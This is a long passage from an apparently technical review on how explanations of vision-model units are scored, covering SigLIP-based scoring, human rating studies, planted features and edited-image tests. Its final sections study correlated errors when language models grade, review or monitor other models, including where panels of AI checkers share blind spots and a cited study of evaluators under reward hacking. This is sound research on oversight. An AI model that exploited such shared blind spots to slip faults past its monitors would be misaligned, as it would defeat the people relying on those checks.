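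Collecting three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 per explanation. The researchers instead chose 180 images per unit and got three ratings of each, for $2.16 per explanation. Rating all 1,000 explanations cost $2,160.

In a trial with ten ResNet-50 units and known ImageNet labels, the raters were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. They also often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers rated images for the same units and scored 0.77, so the raters' disagreement came only partly from ambiguous images.

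Errors of this size are especially damaging for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images and the unit activates on exactly those 50. A rater who mislabels a random 23 per cent of the images would select about 39 of the 50 and nearly 11,500 others. The correlation would be only 0.04, even though the explanation is perfect. Real mistakes probably aren't random, since people are more likely to confuse similar things, but the example shows why human scores can be much lower than SigLIP's even if SigLIP's scores aren't too high.

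### Where SigLIP entered the human scores

To reduce the effect of rater error, the researchers combined the three ratings with a prior, an initial probability that the concept is present. If every rater is wrong 23 per cent of the time, the odds after the ratings are

odds = prior odds × (0.77 / 0.23)^(yes − no)

where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of raters who did and did not select the image. In one analysis, the prior was 5 per cent for every image. In the other, SigLIP supplied a separate prior for each image.

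Suppose SigLIP assigns a probability of 0.9 to the concept "pizza" for an image of a menu board with the word "pizza" on it. The table shows what the ratings imply under each prior.

| Raters who select the board | Probability with the fixed prior | Probability with SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Three | 0.66 | 1.00 |

If two of the three raters correctly reject the board, SigLIP's prior outweighs them. The board's probability averages about 0.52 with SigLIP's prior and 0.03 with the fixed one, over the ratings we would expect from people with this error rate. An analysis with SigLIP's prior therefore can't fully correct SigLIP's confident mistakes.

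The average scores in the final version were as follows.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP alone | ResNet-50, people, fixed prior | ResNet-50, people, SigLIP's prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP alone | ViT-B/16, people, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, people, SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and Weng | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
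| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Oikarinen and Weng's method came first in every column, but whether its lead over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant depended on the prior. With the fixed prior, the lead was not significant on either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). It was significant on both (p < 0.01) when the prior came from SigLIP ViT-L-16-384, the model that Oikarinen and Weng had used to write explanations in their original paper.

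The order of the lower-ranked methods changed too. On ViT-B/16, SigLIP alone ranked the last three methods as MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. People's ratings with the fixed prior reversed that order, and adding SigLIP's prior restored it. The three methods' fixed-prior scores are too close for their order to mean much. But a match between SigLIP's ranking and a human ranking that already includes SigLIP's prior is weak evidence that people agree with SigLIP.

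The earlier version, which used 90 images per unit and two ratings of each, contains a similar reversal on ResNet-50. When SigLIP supplied the prior, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.182 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.166. With a fixed prior, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.150 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.158. The standard errors were 0.010 to 0.013, so either order could be due to chance. In the final version, the two methods are level when the prior is fixed.

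A more favourable reading of SigLIP's influence is that its prior mainly corrects careless ratings, which should make real differences between methods clearer and raise scores. In the trial with known labels, SigLIP's prior did reduce the error. MAIA's score on ViT-B/16 also more than doubled with the prior. Since MAIA relies on GPT-4o and not on SigLIP, the increases can't all come from SigLIP favouring its own explanations. Taking the prior from SigLIP 2 instead hardly changed the results, but SigLIP 2 also learned from WebLI, so this is a weak test of whether an unrelated model would give the same results. The comparison with the fixed prior is more useful, because SigLIP has no part in combining those ratings.

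### Which images people saw

SigLIP also influenced which images the raters saw, whichever prior the researchers used. Most concepts are rare, so 180 random images would often include no examples. The researchers therefore favoured images that SigLIP expected to contribute most to the correlation. If N is the number of images in the dataset, the probability of drawing image x is

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 / N

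where q_SigLIP(x) is proportional to the size of the product of the unit's activation and SigLIP's prediction, after scaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The calculation then gives each drawn image a weight of (1/N) / q(x). An image that is ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counts a tenth as much.

These weights remove the bias on average over many repetitions of the study. Even if SigLIP scores an image as irrelevant, each draw is still at least a fifth as likely to pick it as under random sampling, and the image counts for correspondingly more, up to five times as much, when it is picked. A single study, however, may miss a rare kind of image entirely.

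Whether people catch a shared mistake therefore depends on its direction. Suppose the unit activates on menu boards and SigLIP mistakes them for pizza. The unit's activation and SigLIP's rating for pizza are both high, so the boards are likely to appear in the sample. With the fixed prior, the raters can then lower the score, which makes the study well suited to finding this kind of error.

It is much less suited to finding things that both the unit and SigLIP miss. Suppose the explanation is "hammer" and, of 50,000 images, 200 show an obvious hammer, and both the unit and SigLIP respond to all of them. Another 100 show a small hammer on a crowded workbench, and neither responds. If a person found every hammer, the explanation would score 0.82. The chance of drawing at least one of those 100 images is about 7 per cent with 180 draws, and less than 4 per cent with the 90 draws of the earlier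 version. In nearly all studies, the raters would see none of them, so even perfectly accurate ratings would give a score of about 1.

The paper's simulations show how much the sampling depends on SigLIP. The researchers grouped ResNet-50's 2,048 units by how well SigLIP recognised the concept describing each unit, as measured by AUROC, and then estimated each unit's correlation from 180 images.

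| SigLIP's AUROC for the concept | Units | Relative error, random images | Relative error, images chosen with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

SigLIP's guidance reduced the error by a factor of more than seven for the half of the units whose concepts it recognised almost perfectly. It made almost no difference for the tenth whose concepts SigLIP hardly recognised. Poor guidance was at least no worse than random sampling on average, but the study is least precise for these poorly recognised units, which are the ones where we would most want people to correct SigLIP.

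### How reliable "reliable" is

*Beyond Top Activations* calls scoring with SigLIP alone a "reliable cheap alternative", with an error only about 15 per cent higher than the human study's, but still treats human evaluation as the gold standard. In the trial with known labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation used without SigLIP. The main study collected 540 ratings per explanation, so SigLIP may well have been more accurate than the raters for concepts like those in the trial.

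The trial used ImageNet class names that the researchers considered fairly unambiguous. Most of them name a single object, and dual encoders do best on explanations of that kind. The result is good evidence that SigLIP can judge "lighthouse", but little evidence about whether it can judge "a red tin next to a blue bottle" or "dog but no ball", which the trial didn't include.

A test that uses neither SigLIP's scores nor human ratings also gives some support for ranking Oikarinen and Weng's method first. For each class in another dataset, the researchers found the ResNet-50 unit whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that unit picked out images of the class. Explanations from Oikarinen and Weng's method led to the best units on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect. On Places365, the two methods were practically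 tied, at 0.727 and 0.726. The method therefore probably does rank first, though its lead may be smaller than it is in SigLIP's scores.

Rankings of methods are easier to get right than scores of single explanations, because many errors cancel or affect all methods equally. Suppose SigLIP overrates one explanation in 20 by 0.5, whichever method produced it. Every method's average rises by 0.025, so the ranking stays the same. But a researcher who relies on one of the overrated explanations will be badly misled. If SigLIP overrates only the explanations that a SigLIP model produced, the same error rate accounts for about half of the 0.051 lead that Oikarinen and Weng's method had over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50.

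Scores also vary a lot between units. With the fixed prior, CLIP-Dissect's average of 0.102 on ResNet-50 had a standard error of 0.009. For 100 units, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly as large as the average. Two sets of scores can therefore have similar averages and still differ widely on individual units.

Comparing SigLIP's score with the fixed-prior human score for each of the 1,000 explanations would better test whether SigLIP can judge a single explanation. Rater error would add noise to the comparison, so it would be worth re-examining the images behind the largest disagreements, especially those that SigLIP gives a high probability and all three raters reject. With an error rate of 23 per cent, all three raters would wrongly reject an image only about once in 80 times.

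## Tests with a known right answer

In the trial for the human study, raters mislabelled nearly a quarter of the images, and SigLIP helped choose the images for the main study. A researcher can avoid both problems by setting the right answer before anyone scores an explanation. Several methods do this, but each leaves some part of the scoring untested.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure of agreement separately from the labels, which record how well an explanation applies to each image. They took units with known concepts and correct labels, damaged the labels in two ways, and checked whether the score fell:

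- In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too specific.
- In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates an explanation that is too general.

A measure passed if the score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units in both tests. Of 18 measures, five clearly passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows the percentage of real units whose score fell.

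| Measure | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Share of the strongest images that fit the explanation | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| AUROC, labels used to find active images | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| AUROC, activations used to find labelled images | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Correlation, half the sample strongly activating | 87.8 | 60.3 |

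Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit activates on one image in 1,000 and the labels match it perfectly. Doubling the number of positive labels makes half of them wrong, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.71. AUROC, the metric embedding scoring uses, drops only to 0.9995, because the extra labels mislabel only about one in 1,000 inactive images. Testing equal numbers of active and inactive images doesn't help, since AUROC doesn't depend on their ratio.

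Correlation also fails when strongly activating images make up half the sample. Chiaburu and colleagues sample this way for their simulation score, using five strongly activating images and five random ones.

However, a sound measure can't correct wrong labels. Correlation passes both tests, but in the apple example the wrong explanation still got a perfect correlation score. Oikarinen and colleagues altered the labels at random, whereas a dual encoder makes errors on particular kinds of image, which may be the same kinds that the target model confuses.

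### Planted features

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested scoring methods on 80 invented features. Each feature follows a rule that makes it respond strongly to one kind of text, moderately to a second and not at all to a third. It comes with a correct explanation and a reversed one that only swaps "strongly" and "moderately". Because the rule defines the feature, we know for certain which explanation is right.

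A language model then applied several scoring methods to both explanations, using 18 sets of three passages per feature. In DAME, Zhang and Wang's method, the model ranks the three passages in each set by activation. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A method in which the model estimates the activation on a fixed scale did so for 67, and methods in which it judges only whether the feature is active did so for at most 22.

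Yes-or-no methods should do badly here because both explanations name the same passages as active, but two of them did worse than guessing. If a tie counts as half a success, the published margins imply success rates of 31 and 24 per cent, so these methods scored the reversed explanation higher more often than the correct one. DAME has an advantage in this test because it checks for exactly the difference between the two explanations. The result is good evidence that yes-or-no scoring misses differences in strength, but weaker evidence that DAME is better in general.

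The same design would work for image scorers if a researcher defined the unit by what each picture is known to contain. For example, a planted unit could have an activation of 1 on every picture of a red tin next to a blue bottle, and 0 on the same scenes with the colours swapped. The scorer would then rate the explanations "a red tin next to a blue bottle" and "a blue tin next to a red bottle". A pure bag-of-words scorer would give both the same score.

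Researchers can also build units that respond to different concepts with different strengths. Oikarinen and Weng's explanations can be weighted lists of concepts, so a unit that responds twice as strongly to lighthouses as to church towers has the correct explanation 2 × "lighthouse" + 1 × "church tower". The reversed explanation swaps the weights.

A planted unit isn't part of any network, so it can't share a blind spot with the scorer. The test therefore measures the scorer's own failings. Checking whether a real target model shares those failings requires running it on the same pictures.

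### One change in a photograph

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches sparse-autoencoder features from CLIP and DINOv2 to attributes that people marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped breast. An attribute can match a combination of up to three features. The paper then tests the matched features on pairs of images that differ in one attribute.

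They built two sets of pairs with the image generator Flux2. In synCUB, with 2,933 pairs, the generator changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from solid to spotted. In synCOCO, with 2,534 pairs, it removes one kind of object from an everyday scene. The score is

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

where Δadd is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, counting +1 if they switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if they stay the same. Δrem is the same average for the removed attribute. A perfect score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added.

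TAPAScore fell almost to zero when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations. The Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's strongest images are, was nearly the same in all three cases. This is a serious problem for measures that rely on image similarities computed by another model.

Some of the edited pairs contain errors. A classifier flagged 54 per cent of the synCUB edits, and people checked those and removed 130. In a second, blind check of a sample, people rejected 10.7 per cent of the unflagged pairs and 20.7 per cent of the flagged ones. The first check had removed only about 8 per cent of the flagged pairs, so the final error rate may be somewhat above Klotz and colleagues' estimate of 10 per cent. People checked every pair in synCOCO.

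Features matched to attributes that nobody meant to edit also switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases on synCUB and 12 per cent on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but they mean either the edits or the features are less selective than the design assumes.

One example from Klotz and colleagues looks much like a binding error. The features matched to "orange upperparts" activated strongly on birds whose orange plumage was on the underside. They suggest that the features represent the colour but not its location. A scorer that also ignores location would give "orange upperparts" a high score, even though the human labels show that it is wrong.

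TAPAScore uses no dual encoder or written explanation. To test a scorer, a researcher could compare how similar it rates a text such as "a bird with a spotted breast" to each of the two images in a pair. That would test whether the scorer recognises single attributes and objects, but not whether it detects exchanged colours or reversed relations, because neither set contains them.

### Pictures drawn from the explanation

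Labelled photographs cover only the concepts that someone has annotated. To score any explanation, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate the images instead:

1. An image generator draws pictures of the explanation, 50 in most of their experiments.
2. The target model processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and a program records the unit's activations.
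3. The program compares the two sets of activations.

They use two measures. AUC is the AUROC without credit for ties, here the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. MAD, the mean activation difference, also reflects how much more. If b stands for the activations on generated pictures and a for those on control photographs, then

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

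Kopf and colleagues checked the method on the output units of four ImageNet classifiers, where the class name is the right answer. For ResNet-18, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random names 0.47. The corresponding MAD values were 6.46 and −0.11. The method therefore easily rejects unrelated explanations, but this check didn't include close alternatives.

Both measures can fail to detect that an explanation is too narrow. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on any dog and 0 on everything else, and a tenth of the control photographs show dogs. The control activations then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Pictures of "dog" and pictures of "beagle" all have an activation of 5, so both explanations get an AUC of 0.9 and a MAD of 3.0. The test never includes a poodle labelled "not a beagle", which would expose the mistake. This is why both measures fail the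 missing-labels test. Averages over the strongest images instead favour explanations that are too broad.

The generator may also confuse the same combinations that a dual encoder does, especially since some generators use CLIP's text encoder. If it assigns the colours at random, about half the pictures for "a red cube and a blue ball" will be right, and so will about half the pictures for "a blue cube and a red ball". The two explanations will then score about the same for a unit that responds only to a red cube with a blue ball. If the generator draws the more familiar arrangement for both texts, a wrong explanation can get a high score.

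Kopf and colleagues chose their generator and prompts by measuring how closely generated pictures resembled real photographs of the same class, mainly with CLIP ViT-B/32. This can show whether a submarine looks like a submarine, but it is much less useful for detecting exchanged colours. A person can instead look at the 50 pictures to see what the generator produced.

Abstract explanations are also hard for the image generator to draw. MILAN, which often produces phrases like "white areas" or "similar patterns", scored close to chance on most models. Kopf and colleagues think this difficulty contributed significantly to the low scores, so the scores don't show that MILAN's descriptions are wrong.

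### Changing the unit

Another approach is to change a unit's activation and observe the effect, as Ferrando and colleagues did to get descriptions from a blank image. Using a blank image avoids a common source of error, since the images that activate a feature most strongly may share something the feature doesn't represent. They examined 300 InternVL3 features for which this method pointed to a background, such as branches. For 125 of them, descriptions written from the most strongly activating images, with heatmaps marking the active regions, named an animal instead. They chose these features from cases where the two methods' scores differed most, so the error is probably less common overall.

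An intervention that produces an explanation doesn't show that the explanation is right, so Ferrando and colleagues still had to score the explanations with other models.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raise or lower one feature's activation in the image patches where it is strongest, then use a decoder to convert the changed patch vectors back into an image. The images that most strongly activated one bird feature all showed pale tails, but it was unclear from these images whether the feature represented colour, pose or flight. Raising the feature's activation turned the tail white in the reconstructions.

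To test whether this helps, Gu and colleagues selected 1,000 features and five pairs of images for each. The two images in a pair had similar vectors but very different activations for the feature. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra then predicted which image activated the feature more, using different kinds of evidence. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | Cars, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 |
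|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 62.8 | 61.4 | 74.1 |
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 65.5 | 74.7 |
| Strongest images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| All images and reconstructions | 74.8 | 71.0 | 76.2 |

Adding reconstructions to the strongest and weakest images improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, by up to 1.8 points. Each figure has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single gain. Showing the weakest images helped much more than adding reconstructions. In all eight combinations, written explanations did worse than the strongest images they were based on, even though GPT-5.6-Terra wrote them itself. The explanations evidently lose some of what the images show.

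The right answer in this test is the feature's real activation, which doesn't depend on CLIP. But the reconstructions come from the target's own vectors, so they can't reliably show a difference that those vectors omit. The interventions are also imprecise. Gu and colleagues found that activations moved in the intended direction 87.0 per cent of the time for features of the class token, which summarises the whole image, but only 64.4 per cent of the time for patch features.

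### Where the rankings differ

Ferrando and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 show how much a ranking can depend on the measure. "Region overlap" compares the area that a segmentation model selects for the explanation with the area where the feature is active. The masked images show only the active areas.

| Description written from | Region overlap | AUROC, generated pictures | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
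| Intervention alone | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.186 |
| Masked images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.190 |
| Images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.187 |
| Intervention and masked images | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.193 |
| Intervention and heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.189 |

Adding the intervention improves descriptions written from images on all three measures. Heatmaps score better than masks on generated pictures but worse on CLIP and region overlap. Masks may do better on CLIP partly because the CLIP score also uses masked images. The intervention alone comes last on generated pictures but ties for second on region overlap. Gu and colleagues argue that neither CLIP scores nor region overlap can faithfully judge explanations of fine-grained features.

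Scores based on generated pictures can also differ from human ratings. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Kopf and colleagues found that INVERT's explanations had an AUC of 0.89, against 0.78 for CLIP-Dissect's. INVERT chooses its labels by maximising the same kind of AUC, but it also scored better on MAD. In *Beyond Top Activations*, CLIP-Dissect scored better than INVERT on this model, both with SigLIP and with human raters. The two studies used different samples of units, so the measure may not be the only reason for the reversal.

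The measures agree about some large differences. On ResNet-50, MILAN scored far below CLIP-Dissect, whether measured with generated pictures or SigLIP simulation. The measures agree less when researchers compare whole autoencoders. Chiaburu and colleagues found that most standard measures correlated only weakly or moderately with each other, and none correlated strongly with their simulation score. That score did correlate with people's results in a small survey (r = 0.62), but with only 14 images the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

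Klotz and colleagues found a similar disagreement on synCOCO. Autoencoders whose features matched the human labels better did not generally have higher TAPAScores, and with one feature per attribute they tended to have lower ones. A feature can therefore match an attribute in ordinary photographs without responding properly when that attribute changes.

### Four pairs to test a scorer

A researcher can combine planted units with edited images to find out which explanations a scorer can judge. The following protocol uses four pairs of texts. Within each pair, the same content words appear in a different arrangement:

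1. **Swapped colours:** "a red tin next to a blue bottle" and "a blue tin next to a red bottle".
2. **Reversed relation:** "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup".
3. **Reversed exclusion:** "a dog but no ball" and "no dog but a ball". The nouns stay in the same order because CLIP and SigLIP give more weight to early words.
4. **Swapped object and writing:** "an apple beside the word 'pear'" and "a pear beside the word 'apple'".

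For each pair, the researcher prepares 100 scenes in two versions, one for each text, keeping everything else as similar as possible. People check all 400 scenes, and no dual encoder helps select them. One planted unit activates only on the first version of each scene, and another only on the second, so each text is the correct explanation of one unit.

The scorer then computes the similarity of both texts to both versions. For each text, the researcher counts how often its own version is closer than the other. The researcher also counts how often the correct pairing has the larger sum, as in GroupMatch. Guessing would give about 50 on all three counts. These results are for an invented scorer:

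| Pair | First text chooses correctly | Second text chooses correctly | Correct pairing has larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped colours | 71 | 44 | 68 |
| Reversed relation | 55 | 47 | 52 |
| Reversed exclusion | 78 | 21 | 49 |
| Object and writing | 31 | 35 | 22 |

With swapped colours, the scorer tends to give the first version a higher score whichever text it is compared with, so a single explanation's score isn't reliable. But the correct pairing scores higher 68 times, which is well above chance. A researcher who averages over many images can therefore use the scorer to help choose between an explanation and its reverse.

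The results for the reversed relation are too close to 50 to be useful. For the exclusion, the scorer usually picks the dog with both texts, so it is ignoring "no". In the last pair, it responds to the writing instead of the object and usually scores the wrong explanation higher. More images would only make that wrong result more certain.

The researcher should then count how many of the real explanations depend on each distinction. If 1,900 of 2,048 are single nouns, it matters little for those 1,900 if the embedding model fails the first three pairs, but failing the fourth could affect any of them whose test images contain writing. If the explanations include numbers or parts of objects, the researcher should add pairs for these, such as "three cups and two plates" and "two cups and three plates".

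Finally, the researcher runs the target model on the same 800 images. Suppose a real unit has the explanation "a red tin next to a blue bottle" but activates equally on both versions of the scenes. The explanation is then too specific, because swapping the colours doesn't affect the unit's activation. If the scorer also rates the two versions alike, it shares the unit's blind spot, and its score would not have revealed the mistake.

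## Correlated error when AI systems check AI systems

A researcher who scores explanations with SigLIP is using one AI system to check a claim about another. Developers now do this on a much larger scale, using language models to grade other models' answers, review their code and monitor them for misbehaviour. These checkers can also share blind spots with the systems they check, and for language models, researchers have measured the overlap directly.

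### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers examine the same faulty outputs, and they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of them. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√[m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)]

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no variables. The product m₁·m₂ is the share that two independent checkers would both miss, and the other term is the share added by the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 10 per cent, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

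| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A moderate-sounding correlation between two checkers' errors can mean that one checker is useless. If one misses 10 per cent of faults and the other misses 2 per cent, they can both miss at most 2 per cent, so the highest possible correlation is 0.43. At that value, the weaker checker catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

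### Nine judges that count as two

With a larger panel, researchers often average the judges' scores. If the errors of n judges have the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For independent judges it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

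Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimated that a panel of four models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, corresponding to an average correlation of 0.56. They also cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, whose title describes a similar result.

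The effective number describes the average error, but neither it nor any set of pairwise correlations can show how often all the judges are wrong together. Each of the two invented panels below has three judges that each miss 100 of 1,000 faulty answers, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

| | No judge misses | One misses | Two miss | All three miss | Majority vote misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
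| Panel A | 855 | 0 | 135 | 10 | 145 |
| Panel B | 810 | 135 | 0 | 55 | 55 |

If one objection is enough to block an answer, panel A lets through 10 faulty answers and panel B lets through 55. Under a majority vote, panel A lets through 145, more than one judge alone would. Josef Chen made the same point about voting in a 2026 study of 67 language models, which Afrin and Shihab discuss.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 language models it examined were wrong on the same 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a collection of over 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. If each model had been wrong 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, we would expect only about three such questions. For a few of the 160, the answer key may be wrong and the models right.

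*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, suggests that correlated error persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors. Correlation probably explains much of it, but a vote can also trail the best model because weaker models outnumber it.

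At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

### When both models are wrong

A judge can be wrong about a question and still reject a wrong answer if its own mistake is different. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used 71 models from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 from Hugging Face's, both of which are public.

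On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed on 42 per cent of shared errors, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of their shared errors.

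Random choice is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If independent models, when wrong, chose the three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, they would agree on 54 per cent of their shared errors (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Some of the agreement therefore probably comes from the questions rather than from any relationship between the models. Vision models can likewise fail together because an image is blurred.

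Some pairs of models agree on their errors more than others, and tempting wrong options alone don't explain the difference. On Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company.

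Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. Then

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right)

The table applies this to 1,000 questions and a hypothetical judge that answers 800 of them correctly. When the judge and the model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

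| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 600 | 900 |
| Both right | 540 | 750 |
| Judge wrong, model right | 60 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 140 | 50 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 84 | 30 |
| Judge marks correct | 624 | 780 |

The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, so it measures a gap of 156 questions when the real gap is 300. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges on HELM. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company.

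Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Using different models did little to protect applicants whom most of the models ranked low.

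### Judges score similar models higher

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity between models over all questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. They started from the κ measure, which Geirhos and colleagues used for vision models and which already corrects for accuracy.

The older κ counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident a model is. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects both. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, the observed agreement is

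c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

This is how often the models would give the same answer if each picked options at random with its own probabilities. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two independent models would then agree with probability

c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂)·w

where w is the chance of agreeing on a wrong option by luck, or 1/3 for questions with four options. The final step is the same as for κ:

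CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, with both right on 680 and both wrong on 80, and each gives its chosen option a probability of 1. The older κ is 0.25 regardless of which wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.31 if they choose the same wrong option on all 80 questions they both get wrong, and 0.08 if they never do. Like Kim and colleagues' baseline, CAPA's baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so a popular wrong option raises CAPA too.

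Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

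The 0.84 correlation overstates the effect of similarity, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. They can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its ability. Judges could score similar models higher without preferring them, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

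Differences between models also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, with larger gains on tasks where the two models had been less similar (r = −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). The smaller model evidently supplied some knowledge that the larger one lacked.

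If useful differences come from dissimilar models, growing similarity between models would reduce them. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to reverse this trend.

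Two capable checkers can miss fewer faults between them than two weak ones, even when their errors are more correlated. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults with a correlation of 0.3, 3.7 per cent of faults get past both. If two better models each miss 2 per cent with a correlation of 0.6, only 1.2 per cent get past both. But the second checker helps less in the better pair, where it catches 39 per cent of the faults the first one misses, compared with 63 per cent in the weaker pair.

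### Where reviewers from different companies help

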